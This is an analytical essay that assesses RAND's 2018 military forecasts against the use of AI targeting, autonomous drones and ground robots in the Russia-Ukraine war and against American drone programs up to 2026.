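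Delta's streaming service, VEZHA, now uses AI to rank live feeds by how much is happening in them, so analysts spend less time watching empty fields. The software also searches blurred or high-altitude recordings for objects that people tend to miss. In early 2025, people still did most of the classifying and logging.

The published times cover only the beginning of the targeting cycle. CSIS reports that Zvook, a microphone network that uses AI to tell drones from missiles by sound, usually puts a detection into Delta within 12 seconds. A Ukrainian deputy defense minister says that ePPO, a phone app, sends civilians' sightings to air-defense officers in two to seven seconds. Both times end when a mark appears on a map. Someone still has to confirm the target and choose a weapon, and the weapon has to reach the target. An FPV drone flying at 60 kilometers an hour needs ten minutes to cover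 10 kilometers, so saving a minute of analysis would shorten the whole cycle by less than a tenth.

The largest dated reductions in targeting time came early in the war, mostly from networks and drones, and owed little to AI. The *Times* of London reported in May 2022 that GIS Arta, Ukrainian software that passes target coordinates to suitable guns nearby, had cut the time from 20 minutes to one. RUSI researchers found that same year that Russian artillery could respond within three to five minutes if a drone had spotted the target, but took much longer otherwise. AI video analysis can hardly explain the Ukrainian figure, because according to CSIS, no ready-made system could identify Russian equipment in drone footage in 2022.

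AI may well save more time at the end of the cycle than it does by speeding up video analysis. With a hit rate of 15 percent, a unit needs between six and seven flights on average to hit a target, which may move away in the meantime. At 48 percent, it needs about two. No public data show how many minutes this saves.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Claims that a weapon chose its own target are hard to check, because the wreckage looks much the same whether a person or software made the choice. In October 2023 a Ukrainian company told *New Scientist* that its Saker Scout drone had carried out a few attacks without human oversight. This is weak evidence, because the only source was the company selling the drone. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. The evidence for this capability is stronger, because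 investigators had examined captured drones, but it does not show what the software did on any particular flight.

The strongest reports concern the Russian attacks on Kyiv in December 2026. Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, summarizes a *Financial Times* report that Russia was increasingly using drones with AI target detection against the city to get around jamming. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said that under the standard program a jammed drone keeps looking for a target for as long as it has fuel, while under a different program it strikes anywhere.

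Jamming over Kyiv still stops drones that depend on satellite or radio signals, according to *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. But it cannot bring down or redirect autonomous drones, as Beskrestnov explained to Stanovych (2026) in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, and the missiles that work against them are all imported.

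The reports from Kyiv seem to mix three kinds of drone attack. In the first, the drone searches for something resembling a target and then attacks it, which makes it an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. In the second, the drone uses its camera to recognize a building picked by Russian planners, which is terminal guidance. In the third, the drone dives at whatever is below it without selecting a target, which makes it inaccurate rather than autonomous.

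There is therefore fairly good evidence that Russia has drones that search for targets, but poor evidence of how many it uses. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. He thinks Russia is using the city to test and adjust their guidance, but his count does not show how many selected their own targets. Ukrainian officials also have a reason to stress the danger, since they are asking allies for interceptor missiles.

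### Drone groups and robot assaults

Reports of drone "swarms" usually describe small operations. In an earlier CSIS report, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, Bondar listed swarm operations among Ukraine's areas of progress, but in her 2025 study she found only small-scale experiments. In September 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Soldiers set the target, and the software determined when each drone would release its bombs. This is decent evidence of coordination in combat, but with far fewer drones than the hundreds that "swarm" suggests.

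Attacks by ground robots are better documented but involve less autonomy. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and those still working drove back. The attack showed that machines can take soldiers' places at the front, but operators steered them all remotely and made the decisions.

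In the newest case, in late August 2026, Ukraine's Achilles brigade sent ground robots with AI navigation on a 17-hour combat mission, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). The manufacturer, Tencore, called it the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles. But the company is still working on letting the robots continue without an operator, communications or satellite navigation. Ukrainian troops use this model mostly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded.

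### What RAND's AI specialists expected

Forrest Morgan was lead author of RAND's military volume and also led a separate study of AI, which finished in September 2018. For that study, *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) interviewed 29 experts, who did not agree on a timeline. The researchers expected AI to spread steadily through military systems, with significant advances at some point in the 10 to 15 years after 2018. They thought most American development would go into nonlethal uses such as processing intelligence. They advised that a person should authorize each use of lethal force in most cases, but that American forces should be able to match an enemy that adopted full autonomy.

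This forecast is closer to what happened in Ukraine than the overview volume's short phrase about autonomous weapons. Terminal guidance came into use within the forecast period, and people still mostly decide whether to attack. The study also surveyed about 2,500 Americans and found them more willing to accept autonomous weapons if their side was losing. Ukraine, outnumbered and short of soldiers, has been under that kind of pressure for years.

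The specialists were less accurate about Russia. They wrote that it had an advanced robotics program but was more actively pursuing other areas, such as electronic warfare and disinformation. They also had reason to believe Moscow cared about the operational risks of AI, because "no military or political leader wants lethal weapons that are unreliable". The attacks on Kyiv suggest an exception, since a government willing to terrorize a city may not much mind which building a drone hits.

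### Is autonomy arriving, or do people still decide?

Autonomy is arguably arriving one task at a time. In his introduction to the CSIS collection *War and the Modern Battlefield* (Jones and Daniels, 2025), Eliot Cohen calls military AI pervasive and expects it to affect how far people control combat. Autonomous navigation, recognition and terminal guidance all exist. A developer who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that both sides could already combine them but seldom did. Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

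Others argue that people still fly the drones and decide on most strikes. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that automatic decision-making was "still missing" on the Russian side, where operators still set the target. Drones also still rely on live links to their operators. Three days after new speed limits took effect on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, in November 2026, every Ukrainian mission that used the service had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska. Drones that needed no operator would have been much less vulnerable to the limits.

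The skeptical view is correct for the great majority of strikes through 2026. But the main obstacle to full autonomy is poor reliability, and an army can decide to tolerate errors. Russia may already have done so over Kyiv, where hitting the wrong target does it little harm.

### Grades for faster targeting and autonomous weapons

RAND's forecast that AI would speed up the targeting cycle was partly right but deserves little credit. The cycle got faster and AI helps at several points, but the largest measured gains came from drones and shared maps. The forecast was also a fairly safe one to make in August 2018, because the Pentagon's Project Maven had been using AI to analyze drone video since 2017.

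The forecast about autonomous weapons was also partly right. Russia, one of RAND's two near peers, appears to have used weapons that select their own targets, in a war fought across several domains and under a nuclear threat. But such weapons still account for few strikes, and the evidence for them comes mostly from Russia's enemy, Ukraine. "Highly advanced states" was too narrow a description of who would come close to fielding them. Ukraine has put most of the component technologies on cheap drones, and could probably field autonomous weapons in large numbers before 2030 if its commanders accepted the weapons' errors.

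## Who adopted military AI, how fast, and what other forecasters expected

Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone, which it says can choose its own targets, carries a Chinese minicomputer with an American Nvidia processor. Robotics students can buy similar processors, and American export controls did not keep this one out of a Russian weapon. The V2U by itself strongly supports RAND's forecast that the United States would have no monopoly on AI. The forecast did not cover how quickly each army would turn such parts into weapons, or what would slow it down.

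### How Ukraine adopted drones and AI

Ukrainian volunteers began working on military technology well before the 2022 invasion. Aerorozvidka, a group of drone hobbyists and programmers formed in 2014, spent years developing Delta, a shared battlefield map, before the government formally approved it for the armed forces in February 2023. In 2022 charities bought Chinese quadcopters from ordinary dealers, and many units raised money to buy their own.

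The state then became the main customer. In July 2022, the Ministry of Digital Transformation helped launch the Army of Drones, a fundraising and purchasing campaign. Brave1, launched in April 2023, gives grants to defense start-ups and arranges for military units to test their products. The government also let drone makers earn profits of up to 25 percent and lifted import duties on parts. Ukrainian officials say the number of drone makers grew from seven before the invasion to about 500. Units can now earn points for hits confirmed on video and exchange them for equipment in Brave1's online market, so makers soon learn which products soldiers want. However, the points system favors results that a camera can record.

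Foreign companies supplied Ukraine with software and communications. Starlink terminals from SpaceX arrived within days of the invasion, after a Ukrainian minister asked Elon Musk for them on Twitter. The head of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, went to Kyiv in June 2022 to offer its help. In late 2024 the German company Helsing announced a batch of 4,000 strike drones with its AI software. These companies could move faster than a ministry, but they could also refuse requests, as Musk did in 2022 when he declined to switch on Starlink near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet.

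Most of the cheap drone parts came from China. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, and China restricted exports of some drones and components from September 2023, but the trade continued. Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that both countries were still building millions of drones a year from mass-produced Chinese parts. The Ukrainian company Vyriy presented a batch of 1,000 FPV drones with no Chinese components in March 2025, three years into the war.

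### How Russia adopted them

Several of Russia's most effective drones came from outside the Russian state. Iran supplied the Shahed, a small design center in Novgorod developed the fiber-optic drone that Russia used in Kursk, and volunteers built FPV drones for Russian units, much as other volunteers did for Ukrainian ones. In 2018 the state had looked like the obvious source of Russian military AI. When Cohen and colleagues wrote that Russia was investing in the field, they cited Era, a new military research town on the Black Sea.

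The Russian state was better at mass-producing a proven design. A factory at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, began assembling Shaheds in 2023 and then made its own version. In July 2025 Russia launched more than 700 drones and decoys in one night. In August 2024 the defense ministry set up Rubikon, a center that combines skilled drone crews with testing and training, so that successful methods could spread through the army. Ukraine's many small makers and self-funded units have probably innovated faster, but they have left the army with many incompatible models.

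### From first use to wide use

The dates below are approximate, because "wide use" is a matter of judgment.

| Technology | Early version or first use | Wide use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta (Ukraine) | In development by 2017 | Formal approval in February 2023 | About six years |
| FPV attack drones (both sides) | Mid-2022 | Winter of 2023–24 | About 18 months |
| Shahed (Russia) | September 2022, imported from Iran | 2025, with thousands built in Russia each month | Between two and three years |
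| Fiber-optic drones (Russia) | March 2024 | Early 2025 | About a year |
| Terminal guidance (Ukraine) | Trials in 2023 | Still in a small minority of drones in late 2026 | More than three years so far |

Workshops could assemble FPV and fiber-optic drones from parts already on sale, and those types spread in a year or two. AI has spread more slowly. Developers need footage of the right targets from the right angles, every drone needs a working computer and camera, and pilots have to trust the result. Conditions at the front also change within months, so a large order may be out of date when it arrives. Guidance modules are cheap, so their price is unlikely to be the main obstacle, but Ukrainian officials have also complained of a lack of money, saying their factories could build far more drones than the state could afford.

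Delta took the longest, though most of that time was before the full-scale invasion. Wartime need seems to have sped up adoption more than any government program did, so these timelines may not apply to countries at peace.

### Were autonomous weapons limited to advanced states?

RAND's phrase "highly advanced states" was already doubtful in 2018. Israel had been selling the Harpy drone since the 1990s to buyers including China, India and Turkey. The Harpy circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. It meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, although it can attack only one kind of target. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, in 2020. The panel described it as programmed to attack without a data link but did not establish that any Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself.

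Russia's apparent use of such weapons in Ukraine supports the forecast. But Russia's version depends on imported electronics, which suggests that access to commercial parts matters more than a highly advanced arms industry. Ukraine, whose income per person was less than half of Russia's before the invasion, has also come close to fielding such weapons.

### Did trust in AI help cause the invasion?

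RAND also suggested that a regional aggressor might go to war because it believed its AI was good enough to change the status quo. Russia was a reasonable candidate, because Vladimir Putin had told students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

The known details of the 2022 invasion plan suggest that Russia was confident for other reasons. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, a Ukrainian general and member of parliament, and three co-authors described the plan in a 2022 study for RUSI. Russia expected to invade over ten days, occupy the country and be ready to annex it by August. The plan relied on speed, deception and the removal of Ukraine's leaders, and it assumed that most Ukrainians would not resist. Putin had argued in a July 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. The invading columns had few drones, and the Russian defense ministry announced a department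 for AI in August 2022, six months after the war began.

No published evidence suggests that AI influenced Russia's decision to invade Ukraine, though nobody outside the Kremlin can rule it out. Russian leaders clearly overrated their modernized army, and its automated command systems may have added to their confidence.

Other parts of RAND's study explain the invasion better. The overview volume's table of geopolitical trends lists Russian insecurity and a desire for a larger sphere of influence as the reasons a war with Russia might start. Morgan and Cohen expected the risk of war to come largely from how states perceived shifts in the regional balance of forces. Russia's leaders badly misjudged that balance, and AI was at most a small part of the error.

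### RAND's two views of the American edge

Morgan and Cohen hoped that AI would restore the American edge, but a table of 13 trends in the overview volume marks AI as a negative for American superiority. The only trend the table marks as clearly positive is the growth of commercial space services. The brief by Cohen and colleagues contains both views of AI. Whether AI helps or hurts American superiority depends on how fast each country adopts it, and neither Morgan and Cohen's summary nor the overview volume forecasts that.

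Commercial space was a good choice for the one positive trend, since Starlink has been vital to Ukraine. But Ukraine's military intelligence reported in February 2024 that Russian troops were also using Starlink terminals, which they had obtained through middlemen.

### The American record since 2023

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a program to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Two years later, officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that it had delivered hundreds. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified and that the Pentagon had moved the program to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

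That group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon had requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Congress had passed neither the bill authorizing the spending nor the bill funding it when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the 2027 defense budget.

The separate Drone Dominance Program aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027. Eleven companies that did well in its first competition were supposed to deliver 22,320 drones within four and a half months. Roblin found that they had delivered 13,440 after more than five months. At the rate expected for 2025, Ukraine would produce that many in about 26 hours.

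Roblin attributes the delay to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts, because American law bars the military from using Chinese ones. The delay therefore results partly from a sensible precaution. Ukraine and Russia build drones faster, but China could cut off much of their supply of parts. The American drones are also improving quickly. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that only 24 percent of the drones in the first competition reached 10 kilometers. In the second, about six months later, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometers. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

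The Pentagon announced in November 2026 that it had delivered more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems to US forces in the Middle East that year. More than 24,000 of them were defenses against drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), and just over 1,300 were one-way attack drones. The first American squadron of such attack drones, whose deployment the military announced in December 2025, flies the LUCAS, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The LUCAS is modeled on Iran's Shahed, so in cheap strike drones, at least, the United States has been copying a country that RAND ranked as a second-tier power. It is also buying from Ukrainians, since a Ukrainian-British partnership scored highest in the first Drone Dominance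 competition.

The Pentagon has kept reorganizing. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put unmanned systems under a single manager in mid-2026. On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to buy drones and bring them into use across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quoted him as saying that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt", not that any one type of drone wins wars. The command is due to begin operating on October 1, 2027, more than four years after Replicator began, under a November 30 memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new command of this kind needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already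 has if Congress does not act.

The United States has done better with targeting software. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, could match the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting staff with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That comparison comes from exercises, without a real enemy jamming the network or shelling the headquarters. It still suggests that Morgan and Cohen's optimism may be right for command software even if the overview volume's pessimism is right for cheap drones, though only a war with a near peer would show which matters more.

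### Did other forecasters do better?

Other forecasters also expected AI to spread. The Pentagon's January 2018 National Defense Strategy warned that rivals and nonstate groups would get new technologies because many would come from commercial companies. Andrew Ilachinski's 2017 report for CNA made a similar argument and described the military as on the verge of a revolution in unmanned and increasingly autonomous weapons. His forecast was partly right. It describes Ukraine and Russia well, but the American armed forces he was writing for were slow to adopt such weapons.

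In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz argued that military AI would spread quickly if it closely resembled civilian AI, and more slowly if it needed specialized military development. This forecast was correct, and it deserves more credit than RAND's because it specified when the spread would be slow. Both sides soon had recognition software running on commercial processors, but Russia still has no equivalent of Ukraine's Delta, which depends on years of work with a particular army.

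The Congressional Research Service explained better than RAND why armies would want autonomous weapons. Its 2019 primer noted that these weapons could operate where an enemy had cut or degraded communications. This proved right, as jamming has driven both armies in Ukraine toward autonomy. The argument was already familiar in 2019, so the agency deserves only modest credit.

Michael O'Hanlon's forecast for Brookings (2018) came out in the same month that RAND gave the Air Force its draft. He assessed military technologies one at a time, as he had in a book in 2000, and rated robotics and AI among the fields likely to see revolutionary change between 2020 and 2040. Developments so far point toward the change he predicted, but with 14 years left it is too early to test the forecast. His method made him less likely to overlook robots than RAND, which concentrated on the causes of conflict.

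Paul Scharre told the Senate Armed Services Committee in November 2015 that warfare would change as existing technologies, such as precision-guided weapons, spread to more countries and groups. This forecast proved correct. He had gone further in *Robotics on the Battlefield* (2014), arguing that large numbers of cheap, expendable robots could make numbers important in war again. T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine officer, argued in 2016 that "small, smart, and cheap" weapons would let weaker countries and groups challenge the United States. Neither predicted millions of modified racing drones, but the idea of fighting with large numbers of cheap weapons was in print by August 2018.

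This comparison is somewhat unfair to RAND. Good forecasts are easy to pick out in hindsight, and robotics specialists can be expected to mention robots, while RAND's team had 35 trends to cover.

### Grades for monopoly, advanced states and trust in AI

RAND correctly forecast that the United States would have no monopoly on AI, but it deserves little credit because the Pentagon had published nearly the same view months earlier. RAND also correctly suggested that key technologies might come from outside the defense industry. This was somewhat more useful because it pointed to where the Russian and Ukrainian armies would find their software, processors and satellite links, though it did not indicate that hobbyists and charities would matter too.

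RAND's claim that highly advanced states would be the ones to fight with autonomous weapons was partly right. Russia fits if "highly advanced" meant militarily powerful, but much less well if it meant technologically advanced. The claim that trust in AI could lead a country to attack cannot yet be tested, and the invasion of Ukraine does not support it.

The RAND study was about as accurate on the spread of AI as the best work of its time, but less informative than Horowitz's. It did clearly worse on cheap drones, which Scharre and Hammes had already written about, and it did not explain why jamming would make autonomy valuable. Its warning about munitions and factories was more original. An Air Force planner who read both RAND and Scharre would have been better prepared than one who read either alone.
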